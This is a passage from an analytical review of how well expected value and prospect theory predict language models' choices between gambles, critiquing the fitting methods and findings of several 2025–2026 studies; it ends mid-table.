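Conversational models changed their answers for reasons that none of the theories covers. The order of the options affected their choices, and switching from gains to losses affected them strongly. Expected value predicts the opposite choice once gains become losses. Reasoning models mostly followed this pattern, but conversational models often departed from it, and did so more than people did.

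Most conversational models moved closer to maximizing expected value (EV) when they had to add one sentence of explanation to their answer. Asking for a brief mathematical explanation often moved them away from it again, but both requests made Claude Haiku less like an EV maximizer. Four reasoning models hardly reacted, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking and Olmo-3-32B-Think changed noticeably when asked for mathematics. The prompts asked for a letter "plus" an explanation, and Ge and colleagues did not test whether it matters if the explanation comes before or after the choice.

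These effects limit how accurately any theory of value can predict choices, because a formula that uses only payoffs and probabilities predicts the same choice rate under all three instructions. If a language model chooses a gamble at a rate of 0.9 under one instruction and 0.3 under another, the best single prediction is 0.6, which leaves a squared error of 0.09 under each.

### Training or reasoning

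The open models help explain why the groups differ, because some come in two versions from the same developer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like a conversational model and its mathematical counterpart like a reasoning model. The two versions of Qwen3-30B and of Olmo-3-7B differed in the same way. Ge and colleagues conclude that training for mathematical reasoning accounts for the difference.

The intermediate versions of Olmo 3 show how the fit changed during training. Its developers trained the thinking and instruction-following versions in three stages: imitation of example answers, learning from preferred answers, and reinforcement learning. With stated probabilities, prospect theory predicted the choices of the thinking version of Olmo-3-7B almost perfectly after the first stage, and the later stages changed little. With payoff histories, the correlation between predicted and observed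 choice rates rose from 0.61 after the first stage to 0.96 after the second and 1.00 after the third. For the instruction-following version, the correlation was lower at every stage in both settings.

But the developers started the instruction-following version from the thinking version's first-stage checkpoint, so it had already received the first stage of reasoning training. Further training on ordinary answers was enough to make it conversational. Whether a language model works through the problem before it answers may matter more than whether it received reasoning training. Ge and colleagues did not separate the two explanations, which would require making a thinking model answer at once and a conversational model reason first.

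### Five formulas for the same choices

Ge and colleagues fitted five formulas to the choice rates by minimizing mean squared error:

- **EV with noise** has only a sensitivity parameter.
- **Prospect theory with fixed noise** has an exponent, loss aversion and a weighting parameter, with the sensitivity set at 1.
- **Full prospect theory** adds a free sensitivity to those three.
- **Prospect theory with two sensitivities** drops loss aversion and uses one sensitivity for gains and another for losses.
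- **Regret theory** values an option by comparing its payoffs with those of the other option.

The table gives the range of errors for the commercial models when the probabilities were stated.

| Formula | Free parameters | Reasoning models | Conversational models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensitivities | 4 | 0.001–0.014 | 0.015–0.053 | 0.004 |
| Full prospect theory | 4 | 0.002–0.019 | 0.015–0.063 | 0.004 |
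| Regret theory | 3 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.03–0.10 | 0.01 |
| Fixed noise | 3 | not published | not published | not published |
| EV with noise | 1 | not published | not published | not published |

The most important row is empty because Ge and colleagues published the fitted sensitivities for EV but not how well it predicted choices. Their conference version, published in July 2026, has the same gap, so their tables don't show how much prospect theory improves on EV.

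The sensitivities allow a partial reconstruction. Ge and colleagues divided payoffs by the largest one in each batch, and the tiny errors for GPT-5.1 are plausible only if each pair was its own batch. On that assumption, EV with noise predicts the following rates of choosing the higher-EV option.

| Chooser | Sensitivity | 100 or 96 | 5,000 or 3,500 | 7 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 | 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
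| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 745 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 95 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 18 | 0.52 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1, people | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a language model always took the option with the higher EV, the first row would have a mean squared error of about 0.0002. GPT-5.1 must be close to that. Prospect theory fitted to its choices also favors the higher EV in all six questions and has an error of only 0.001, so the three extra parameters can hardly improve on EV here.

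In the last row, by contrast, GPT-4.1 and people have a sensitivity of 0.01, the lowest value the program allowed, so EV predicts their choices no better than guessing. The other conversational models fall in between. For Claude Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash, EV predicts a clear preference only in the pair with 5,000 and 3,500, where the gap in EV is largest relative to the payoffs.

A conversational model with a low sensitivity may be choosing by position rather than at random. Ge and colleagues mention about 20 valid answers per condition, which suggests that they pooled the ten answers from each order of the options before fitting. If so, a model that always picked the first option would have a choice rate of 0.5 on every pair, the same as one that chose at random.

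The error of 0.004 for people is also less impressive than it looks, because their choice rates varied little between questions. A formula that always predicted their average rate would have an error of roughly 0.01.

### Why two of the rivals could not win

Prospect theory with fixed noise could not fit the reasoning models' choices well. With payoffs scaled to at most 1, the values of two gambles with only gains differ by at most 1, so at a sensitivity of 1 the predicted choice rate must lie between 0.27 and 0.73. If a language model makes the same choice every time it is asked a question about gains, the squared error on that question is therefore at least 0.07.

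Regret theory assumes that a chooser anticipates learning what the other option would have paid. Ge and colleagues score a payoff difference $d$ as

$$Q(d) = d + \kappa\,\operatorname{sgn}(d)\,|d|^{a},$$

where $\kappa$ sets the weight of regret or rejoicing and $a$ its curvature. The value of option A is

$$R_A = \sum_i p_i\, Q(x_{A,i} - x_{B,i}),$$

and a logit compares $R_A$ with $R_B$.

The sum should run over all combinations of the two options' payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If it does, then at $\kappa = 0$ the value $R_A$ is the difference in EV, and regret theory contains EV with noise as a special case. Its best fit to GPT-5.1 could then not be worse than EV's, but the error of 0.15 is inconsistent with this.

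The published formula seems instead to match payoffs in the order listed, prize with prize and nothing with nothing. If so, it favors the larger prize in every pair of gains and can never predict that a model will prefer the 4 to the 7. With GPT-5.1's fitted values, it predicts that the larger prize is chosen at rates of about 0.72, 0.93 and 0.61 in the three pairs. An EV maximizer would choose it at rates of 1, 1 and 0, so the error is 0.15, the same as the published figure. The poor scores are therefore evidence against this formula, but regret theory itself remains untested on these choices.

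### Identical formulas and an undescribed split

The two four-parameter versions of prospect theory are the same function on these gambles. No pair mixes gains with losses, so loss aversion only multiplies the sensitivity for losses. An agent with a sensitivity of 8 and loss aversion of 0.8 is equivalent to one with sensitivities of 8 for gains and 6.4 for losses.

Yet for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ge and colleagues report an error of 0.017 for one version and 0.030 for the other. Both versions could have reached the lower error, so the fitting program must have failed to find the better solution for one of them, unless the two fits used different data. Differences of about 0.01 between formulas in this study are therefore too small to interpret.

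The paper reports scoring the formulas on held-out data but never describes the split. With only three pairs of gambles, there are few good ways to split the data. If the questions were divided at random, the fitting data probably included every gamble in the test data under another instruction, which would leak the test answers into the fit.

Holding out an entire pair would have made prediction much harder. An agent with a linear value function and a weighting parameter of 0.8 makes the same choices as an EV maximizer in the first two pairs, but in the third it takes the 7 where an EV maximizer takes the 4. Fitting prospect theory to an EV maximizer's choices in the first two pairs could easily produce those parameters, so the near-perfect scores for most reasoning models suggest that each pair appeared in both the fitting and the held-out data.

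The comparisons also did not penalize extra parameters. This matters little where expected value (EV) already predicts almost every choice, since any penalty would favor EV. It matters more for the conversational models, where four parameters were fitted to choices on only six different gambles with stated probabilities.

### The objection that these models are only calculating

A skeptic could say that EV predicts reasoning models' choices only because the questions are arithmetic exercises. A model trained on mathematics will multiply 5,000 by 0.8 whether or not it has an attitude to risk. This would not make the predictions wrong, but it would limit them to settings where the model can and does calculate.

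Earlier models provide good evidence that calculation matters. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) used 9,831 problems from a large collection of human choices between gambles. (This group is different from Liu, Tang and colleagues, who studied personas.) In one task, meant to simulate human participants, the language models chose between two gambling machines. The table gives the correlation between their choices and those of an EV maximizer. The correlation for people was 0.48.

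| Language model | Answered at once | Reasoned first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.29 | 0.93 |

The choices of all four models were closer to expected value than people's when the models reasoned first, but further from it when they answered at once. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the models to predict another person's choices, and they conclude that language models predict people will act more rationally than they do.

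The simulation task is weaker evidence for that conclusion because the prompt did not mention imitating a person. It told the model to choose "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which encourages an EV calculation. The comparison is still useful evidence about the models' own choices, since the same model with the same goal followed EV much more closely when it could reason.

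Liu and colleagues also fitted 18 theories to GPT-4's predictions of a person's choice when the model answered without reasoning. EV had a mean squared error of 0.161. Expected utility lowered it to 0.1144, and prospect theory to 0.1143, so a curved utility function improved the fit considerably and adding probability weighting barely changed it. The priority heuristic did worse than EV, at 0.190. This is the closest thing so far to a test of that heuristic on a language model. The best formula, at 0.098, combined taking probabilities as stated with nearly ignoring them.

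### Payoff histories as a test

Payoff histories make calculation harder. The prompt gives no probabilities, so a language model has to add up 20 or 100 payoffs or count how often each occurs. If expected value predicted choices only when the arithmetic was easiest, it should fail to predict them here.

Expected value (EV) with noise mostly held up for the commercial reasoning models. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed close to EV, and Gemini-2.5-Pro departed from it somewhat more. The conversational models' choices were far from EV, in the direction of human choices. The table gives Ge and colleagues' results for prospect theory with two sensitivities, as ranges within each group.

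| Group | Correlation, stated | Error, stated | Correlation, histories | Error, histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial reasoning | 0.96–1.00 | 0.001–0.014 | 0.94–0.98 | 0.009–0.025 |
| Open reasoning | 0.99–1.00 | 0.000–0.004 | 0.54–1.00 | 0.001–0.032 |
| Commercial conversational | 0.55–0.87 | 0.015–0.053 | 0.45–0.58 | 0.047–0.106 |
| Open conversational | 0.57–0.73 | 0.030–0.041 | 0.44–0.50 | 0.020–0.070 |
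| People | 0.79 | 0.004 | 0.53 | 0.022 |

Histories also test the formulas better, because random draws turn three pairs into dozens of different gambles. The stated gambles that pay 100 and 96 differ in expected value by only 0.36. After 20 draws from each, their average payoffs typically differ by about 12, and the gamble with the lower expected value has the higher average almost half the time. A language model that relies on the drawn payoffs will therefore choose differently from one history to the next.

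On these richer data, the fitted version with two sensitivities was almost identical to EV. For the three commercial reasoning models, its exponents were between 0.98 and 1.01 and its weighting parameters between 0.99 and 1.00. The program started some of its searches at exactly 1, so it may have stayed near that starting point. Because the fitted formula is so close to EV, its scores are a good stand-in for the missing EV scores.

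Full prospect theory uses the same function, but its fitted parameters were further from 1. Compared with the version close to EV, it reduced the error from 0.009 to 0.005 for DeepSeek-R1, from 0.025 to 0.021 for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 0.010 to 0.001 for GPT-5.1. Departing from EV thus lowered the error by less than 0.01 for each model, and part of that gain could come from ties. For example, a history with fourteen payoffs of 5,000 in twenty averages exactly 3,500, the same as the sure amount, so EV can only predict equal chances of choosing either.

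The objection is stronger for the open reasoning models. Most of them moved sharply away from EV when histories replaced probabilities. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from almost perfectly predictable to a correlation of 0.54, despite its training in mathematics. Olmo-3-7B-Think remained almost perfectly predictable, but with an exponent of 0.73 and a weighting parameter of 0.71. Prospect theory might do better than EV for this model, but the EV scores needed to check this are missing.

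### Newer models, and what they do with the expected value

Newer models seem to need less written reasoning to follow EV. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had language models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens (a made-up currency) and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. Averaged over several formats, only some of which allowed written reasoning, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

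They did not fit prospect theory or any utility function, citing earlier research that found no single stable one for language models. Instead, they fitted a logistic curve to how often the models chose the sure amount, and took the certainty equivalent to be the amount where the curve crosses one half. EV with noise is the special case in which that amount equals the gamble's expected value, so the test can reject EV with noise but cannot show that prospect theory would do better.

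Mikaelson and colleagues describe a certainty equivalent of 9.49 tokens as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble's expected value is 10. The sure amounts rise in steps of one token, so a language model that follows expected value and takes the sure option in a tie will gamble against 9, accept a sure 10, and get a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. An expected-utility agent with an exponent of 0.88 makes the same choices throughout, because it values the gamble at 9.1 tokens. Prospect theory with the median human parameters can be ruled out for GPT-5.6, because it values the gamble at about 7.5 tokens.

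Some models departed further from EV as the stakes rose. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles that paid half or one and a half times their expected value, and raised that value from $10 to $10 million. The prompt stated the expected value, so difficult arithmetic doesn't explain the departure. GPT-5.6 was risk-neutral at $10 but gave up about 8% of the expected value to avoid risk at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 gave up about 10% at $10 and 24% at $10 million. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of EV throughout.

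The usual form of prospect theory does not predict this pattern, because its power value function makes the attitude to risk the same at every stake. With the median human parameters, the agent would give up about 9.5% at every stake. A percentage that rises with the stakes requires a different curve or parameters that change with the stakes.

Context also affected some models' choices. When the tokens were for a human rather than the model itself, Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 to 7.76 and Claude Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98, while GPT-5.6's did not change. In realistic scenarios, most of the newer models stayed close to expected value, but Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of them. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also strongly risk-averse when they managed a pension fund.

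Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) also estimated language models' preferences in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve paper, but their results have no bearing on this comparison because they did not test prospect theory in either of their tasks. In one task, they had open models divide money with another player, and fitted a formula for aversion to unequal shares with a logit for noise. In the other, they had the models accept or reject job offers, and estimated patience from the answers. The job-search formula assumes linear utility of income, so a model that took an early offer to avoid the risk of worse ones would look impatient.

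Mikaelson and colleagues' analysis of written reasoning suggests that calculating EV is not enough to make a language model follow it. They used other language models to classify 13,538 answers that went against EV, from older and newer versions of seven families. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers. Arithmetic mistakes explained at most 5% of any model's departures from EV, except in the GLM family, where they reached 11%. Older models more often gave the details of the scenario priority over EV. Written reasoning does not always show how a model reached its answer, but the choices also changed, and in six of the seven families the newer model went against EV less often.

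## Where no theory of stable values fits

Expected value (EV), expected utility (EU) and cumulative prospect theory (CPT) often assign a gamble different values, but in each theory the value depends only on the gamble's payoffs and probabilities. If one of them describes a language model, the model should rank two gambles the same way whether it chooses between them or names a price for each, and whether the prompt gives the chances in figures or in words. This prediction is doubtful for conversational models, since Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options and a switch from gains to losses affect their choices.

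### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that many people chose the safer of two gambles but priced the riskier one higher, while few did the opposite. This pattern is known as preference reversal.

The reversals in language models mentioned earlier under salience theory come from an experiment that repeated this test on Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The experimenter wrote 28 pairs of gambles, each with a safer and a riskier option. For each pair, one prompt asked which gamble the model preferred, and two others each asked for a selling price for one of the gambles. Each prompt ran ten times at the lowest reasoning setting and ten times at the highest, with no memory of the other answers. The experiment used three formats, which gave probabilities as decimals, gave them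 as fractions, or described the gambles as the model's own. Including eight further pairs used as a check, the experiment collected 25,920 answers.

Suppose the safer gamble pays 12 dollars with probability 0.8 and the riskier one pays 32 dollars with probability 0.3. Both have an expected value of 9.60 dollars. In each theory, the right selling price for a gamble is its certainty equivalent.

| Theory | Price of safer gamble | Price of riskier gamble | Choice |
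|---|---|---|---|
| EV | 9.60 | 9.60 | either |
| EU, exponent 0.88 | 9.31 | 8.15 | safer |
| CPT, human medians | 6.81 | 8.72 | riskier |

EU and CPT predict different choices, but under both, the chosen gamble also has the higher price. This holds for any parameters because more money always has more value, so the gamble with the higher value also has the higher certainty equivalent.

To measure disagreement, let $c$ be the share of choices that go to the safer gamble. Let $v$ be the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble has the higher price, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is

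$$I = c\,(1-v) + (1-c)\,v .$$

The rate is the chance that a model picks one gamble in a randomly drawn choice and prices the other higher in a randomly drawn pair of prices. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, the rate is 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.59. The table gives the averages for the four models when the prompts stated probabilities as decimals.

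| Measure | Lowest reasoning | Highest reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency rate | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Safer gamble chosen, riskier priced higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Riskier gamble chosen, safer priced higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Average gap between $c$ and $v$ | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Most of the disagreement was in the direction Lichtenstein and Slovic found in people. More reasoning reduced the disagreement in all four models, most in Anthropic's and least in OpenAI's.

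The inconsistency rate was low in the eight check pairs, where one gamble was plainly better, so the models could price gambles sensibly. But noise rarely changes the answer when one option is far better, so the check does not show whether noise caused the reversals in the other 28 pairs.

### Whether noise could produce the reversals

*Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between $c$ and $v$ does not prove that choices and prices reflect different values. If a chooser has one stable value for each gamble, $c$ and $v$ are sure to be equal only when choices and prices are equally noisy. If noise can differ between the two tasks but is symmetric, meaning that errors in either direction are equally likely, stable values only require $c$ and $v$ to fall on the same side of one half.

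In most experiments with people, researchers can't apply this condition to individuals because each person answers only once or twice. A language model can answer the same question many times, so the condition can be checked for each model and pair. It also has a simple meaning for the inconsistency rate, which can be rewritten as

$$I = \tfrac12 - 2\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\left(v-\tfrac12\right).$$

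When $c$ and $v$ are on the same side of one half, the product is positive and the rate is at most 50%. A rate reliably above 50% for one model on one pair would therefore rule out stable values with symmetric noise. The published averages of 48.4% and 30.7% are below that limit, so they cannot rule out this explanation.

For example, in every pair, a model might choose the safer gamble 82% of the time and price it higher 53% of the time. Both shares favor the safer gamble, so the model's preference would not have reversed, only become less consistent in pricing than in choosing. These two numbers reproduce the first three figures in the lowest-reasoning column. The gap would be 29% instead of 34%, so the real pairs must have differed from one another.

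This explanation works only if the models favored the safer gamble in most pairs. When a model prefers the riskier gamble, noisier prices would produce disagreement mainly in the opposite direction. In some pairs the riskier gamble had the higher expected value, so an EV maximizer with noisy prices would have produced both kinds of disagreement, but a risk-averse EU agent could still have produced mostly the observed kind. The results for each pair would show which explanation is right.

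Ties also add to the apparent inconsistency. Some pairs had nearly equal expected values, and the experimenter counted prices within 25 cents of each other as equal. If a model prices both gambles at their expected value and the prices tie, $v$ is one half and the inconsistency rate is 50%, whatever the model chooses. A model that also breaks ties toward the safer gamble, as GPT-4o and o3 did in Payne's test, would seem to show only the classic kind of reversal, even though it never prices the riskier gamble higher.

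Pricing errors may also be asymmetric. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes an older argument that the riskier gamble leaves more room for high prices. In the example above, no sensible price for the safer gamble exceeds 12 dollars, while the riskier one could plausibly be priced as high as 32. A chooser who is unsure of both prices can therefore easily overprice the riskier gamble.

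The human evidence is also less clear than is often assumed. O'Donoghue and colleagues collected 323 published experiments, most of which found more caution in choices than in prices. Even under their strictest assumptions about noise and differences between people, only 20% of the experiments were statistically incompatible with stable preferences. They then ran a more powerful test on data in which the same people made choices and gave valuations, assuming that preferences and noise are normally distributed. This test rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments, but choices were more cautious than valuations in only about half of the groups.

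It is well established that language models' choices between gambles disagree with the prices they put on them, but the cause is unclear. EV, EU and CPT cannot explain the disagreement if they assume no noise, or the same noise in choosing and pricing. A version in which prices are noisier than choices has not been ruled out.

### Words in place of probabilities

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* tested whether prospect-theory parameters stay the same when phrases such as "highly likely" replace numerical probabilities. The researchers used 35 pairs of gambles from an earlier study of people in Vietnam, 28 with only gains and seven with both gains and losses. They asked seven language models about each pair 256 times.

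The five open models had to answer without reasoning, while GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash were allowed to reason but not to calculate expected values. The results therefore describe quick answers rather than what these models do when free to work out the problem.

The researchers called a fit reliable if the predicted choice rates were within 0.20 of the observed rates on average and McFadden's pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. Pseudo-R² is the proportion by which a theory reduces the prediction error of a coin flip. The 0.10 threshold is low, because a theory can meet it by giving the actual answers a typical probability of 0.54, compared with 0.50 for a coin flip.

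With numerical probabilities, five of the seven models met both criteria, the exceptions being Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. Qwen2.5-7B met them with the smallest prediction error, 0.047, but its fitted parameters were strange. Its loss aversion was 0.01, the lowest value the search allowed, and its weighting parameter of 3.6 gives a weight of less than 0.02 to a 30% chance.

To find a number equivalent to each phrase, the researchers had each model choose between a numerical chance of winning 100 dollars and one described by the phrase, such as a "likely" chance of winning the same amount. They varied the numerical chance and took the value at which the model chose each option half the time. "Likely" was equivalent to 65% for Qwen2.5-32B, 42% for Llama and 5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

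They then put phrases into one or both options and fitted prospect theory again. For the five open models, the table compares the fits when both options use numbers with the fits when both use phrases.

| Language model | Weighting γ | Loss aversion λ | Average error | Pseudo-R² | Met both criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 → 1.48 | 0.01 → 0.01 | 0.332 → 0.155 | 0.092 → 0.335 | no → yes |
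| Mistral-7B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.57 → 0.27 | 0.155 → 0.075 | 0.132 → 0.130 | yes → yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.65 → 0.99 | 0.01 → 4.00 | 0.047 → 0.157 | 0.116 → 0.032 | yes → no |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.90 → 1.74 | 1.91 → 2.53 | 0.257 → 0.157 | 0.067 → 0.336 | no → yes |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.87 → 0.66 | 1.21 → 1.82 | 0.161 → 0.256 | 0.225 → 0.088 | yes → no |

Four of the five models switched between passing and failing. In three models, the weighting parameter rose from below 1 to above 1, which is usually interpreted as a change from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. Qwen2.5-7B's loss aversion moved from the lowest value the search allowed to the highest. The exponent changed less in most models.

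The researchers conclude that models change their preferences when a prompt expresses the same uncertainty differently. The fits support a weaker conclusion, because the phrases often did not express the same uncertainty. The set needed phrases for 10% and 90%, but Llama treated every phrase as meaning at least 31%. The researchers rescaled the values of the two phrases in each gamble to add up to 100%. After rescaling, the stated 10% became about 26% for Llama, 22% for Mistral and 32% for Qwen2.5-32B, but 11% and 12% for the other two models. The stated 30% changed by no more than three points for any of the five.

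Such mismatches can change which option is right even for a model with perfectly stable values. In the first pair, one option gives a 30% chance of 40 and a 70% chance of 10, and the other gives a 10% chance of 68 and a 90% chance of 5. Their expected values are 19 and 11.3, so an expected-value maximizer takes the first. With Qwen2.5-32B's rescaled values, the expected values become about 18.6 and 25.2, so it takes the second.

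Some of the reworded gambles also made little sense. For Qwen2.5-32B, the reworded second option made a prize of 68 "somewhat likely" and a prize of 5 "almost certain", although only one of them could happen. Rescaling gives the researcher consistent probabilities, but the model may not rescale them.

A probability phrase may also change meaning from one prompt to another. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes earlier research in which language models gave the same phrase a higher probability when it accompanied a statement they treated as true. A model may therefore give "likely" one probability in "likely to win 100 dollars" and another in "likely to lose 21 dollars".

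The researchers also fixed the choice rule's sensitivity at 1. If a model simply answers less consistently when the odds are vague, the fit can only account for that by changing the exponent, loss aversion or weighting. The researchers fitted no rival theory, so it is unclear whether EV or EU with a free sensitivity would have been more stable.

Rewording a gamble without changing its numbers gives cleaner evidence. Mikaelson and colleagues gave four newer models their 20-token gamble in 37 equivalent wordings, such as "5 in 10 times" for "50%". They also tried 31 added sentences that should not have mattered. After they dropped the most variable fifth of the versions, the certainty equivalents of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 differed by less than 0.01 tokens.

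Claude Opus 5's certainty equivalents differed by about 0.9 tokens under both kinds of change, and by 1.5 tokens depending on whether the sure amounts appeared in one prompt or in separate ones. The paper's text describes Claude Opus 5 as the more stable model, but its figures show the opposite. For the other three models, these results support the idea that their values are stable, at least for choices involving a 50:50 gamble.

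### The shape of Gemma's preferences

A theory can also fail in a single format if it predicts the wrong pattern of preferences. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* examined Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's pattern of preferences by plotting gambles with payments of 0, 50 or 100 dollars on the kind of triangle described earlier. Each corner is a sure payment of one of these amounts, and a point nearer to a corner has a higher probability of that payment.

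Lines through equally good gambles, called indifference curves, show how a theory ranks the points. Let $p_0$ and $p_{100}$ be the probabilities of 0 and 100 dollars, and let $k$ be the utility of 50 dollars on a scale where 0 dollars has utility 0 and 100 dollars has utility 1. Expected utility is then

$$EU = (1-k)\,p_{100} + k\,(1-p_0).$$

To keep this constant while $p_0$ rises, $p_{100}$ has to rise $k/(1-k)$ times as fast. That ratio is the same everywhere, which is why EU's curves are straight and parallel. Under CPT, the value is

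$$V = (1-k)\,w(p_{100}) + k\,w(1-p_0),$$

and the required ratio changes with the slope of the weighting function $w$, so the curves bend.

The researchers drew the CPT curves with an exponent of 0.88 and a weighting parameter of 0.52. With these values, CPT predicts choosing 50 dollars for sure over a 50% chance of 100 dollars (0.54 against 0.37). When both chances are a tenth as large, it predicts choosing the 5% chance of 100 dollars over the 10% chance of 50 dollars (0.15 against 0.11). This switch is the common-ratio effect again, and EU rules it out because the lines joining the two gambles in each pair are parallel.

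To map Gemma's preferences, the researchers had it choose between two gambles, then paired the one it chose with a new random gamble. They repeated this 3,000 times. If Gemma chooses each gamble with a probability proportional to some fixed measure of its appeal, it will choose more appealing gambles more often, and the distribution of its choices will map its preferences.

This method assumes that every gamble has one stable value, because choosing in proportion to appeal is the same as a logit choice rule whose values are the logarithms of appeal. The map can therefore show the shape of Gemma's values if they are stable, but not whether they are stable.

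The researchers judged by eye that neither theory matched the map. This mismatch is stronger evidence against EU than against CPT. EU's indifference curves are straight under any utility function, so clearly curved lines in the map would be evidence against the theory itself. CPT's curves change shape with the weighting parameter and bend the other way when it is above 1, so the mismatch is evidence against only the version with roughly human parameters.

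Even the case against EU needs a numerical test. Successive stops in the chain are not independent, because the same gamble stays in place until another replaces it, and the researchers smoothed the map before comparing it. Both the dependence and the smoothing can create or hide curvature. The researchers could simulate an EU agent with logit noise, put its 3,000 choices through the same procedure, and check how often the map looks as curved as Gemma's. They could also fit EU and CPT directly to the original choices and score both on held-out pairs.

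The same study contains further evidence that choices and prices differ. The researchers asked Gemma how much it would pay to play each gamble and drew a second map from the prices, which was much coarser than the map from choices. The shading need not match because the maps use different scales, but the indifference curves should match if Gemma's values are stable. However, only the prompt for prices gave Gemma 100 dollars in starting capital, so an EU agent that cares about total wealth could also have answered the two prompts somewhat differently.

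### A theory that holds within one format

A defender of EU or CPT can reply that the theory was never meant to cover every format at once. A language model might have stable values when it chooses between gambles with stated probabilities, but use some other procedure when it names a price or reads a vague phrase. The theory would then still predict its choices between gambles with stated probabilities.

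Research on people gives this reply some support. Loomes and Pogrebna had people choose repeatedly between a gamble and various sure amounts, and took the amount at which they switched as the gamble's certainty equivalent. Prices obtained this way mostly agreed with direct choices between gambles, and the few remaining reversals were small. When the same people stated their prices directly, the usual reversals were strong. Their choices also contained few cycles. Collins and James (2015) note that an earlier experiment also made reversals less common by having people price gambles in markets with other participants.

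One possible reason is that someone asked to price a gamble starts from the largest prize and adjusts downward too little, while someone asked to choose between gambles focuses more on the chance of winning. A language model could have learned the same habit from human text, or it could have recognized a famous experiment. The experiment with the four models cannot distinguish between these explanations.

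The evidence on language models within one format is mixed. In the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, the models' rankings were stable but the strength of their preferences was not. A theory could therefore correctly predict which option a model usually chooses but be wrong about how often the model chooses it.

Some attitudes to risk may carry over between different tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on steering a drone, prioritizing patients and investing money. In each task, the model rated the danger and then chose an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. Five models ranked in the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two.

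However, a stable order among the models is a much weaker finding than stable values, because all five could become twice as cautious in one task and still keep the same order. Their actions did respond more sharply to perceived danger in some tasks than in others. The study fitted neither an EU nor a CPT model.

Loomes and Pogrebna's method would directly test whether language models have stable values. A researcher would ask the model for selling prices, then infer a second set of prices from its choices between each gamble and a range of sure amounts. If the inferred prices agreed with the model's direct choices between gambles but the stated prices did not, the model would have stable values when choosing and a separate way of setting prices. If even the inferred prices disagreed with those choices by more than symmetric noise allows, a theory of stable values would fail for choices,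 which it was supposed to cover.

The researcher could then fit the theory to the choices and prices twice, once with shared parameters and once with separate ones, letting the amount of noise differ between the two tasks in both fits. Both versions should be scored on gambles not used for fitting. If shared parameters predict as well as separate ones, the model's values do not depend on the format. If only separate parameters predict well, the theory holds within each format, but parameters estimated from prices should not be used to predict choices. If neither version beats a simple rule such as always choosing the gamble with the better chance of winning, there is no reason to attribute stable values to the model.

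## What fitted prospect-theory parameters describe

Suppose a language model answers in a single format and prospect theory predicts its choices almost perfectly. A researcher might then report an exponent of 0.87 and call the model risk-averse. That label is informative only if clearly different exponents would predict the choices less accurately, which a close fit doesn't guarantee.

### Opposite descriptions of the same choices

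Ge and colleagues fitted the two-sensitivity version of prospect theory to choices with stated probabilities. The exponent and weighting parameter were 0.87 and 0.81 for GPT-5.1, and 1.33 and 1.16 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. On the usual reading, GPT-5.1 avoids risk and overweights small probabilities, while Olmo seeks risk and underweights them. The published error was 0.001 for both.

Each of the three pairs offers a larger prize $x$ with probability $p$, or a smaller prize $y$ with a higher probability $q$. Prospect theory favors the larger prize if

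$$\left(\frac{x}{y}\right)^{\alpha} \times \frac{w(p)}{w(q)} > 1 .$$

The first factor is the value of the larger prize relative to that of the smaller one. The second is the weight of the larger prize's lower probability relative to that of the smaller prize's probability. The table gives both factors for EV and for the two fitted sets of parameters, along with their products, which were calculated before rounding.

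| Pair | Exponent, weighting | Value ratio | Weight ratio | Product | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at 0.33, or 96 at 0.34 | 1, 1 (EV) | 1.042 | 0.971 | 1.011 | 100 |
| | 0.87, 0.81 | 1.036 | 0.977 | 1.013 | 100 |
| | 1.33, 1.16 | 1.056 | 0.965 | 1.019 | 100 |
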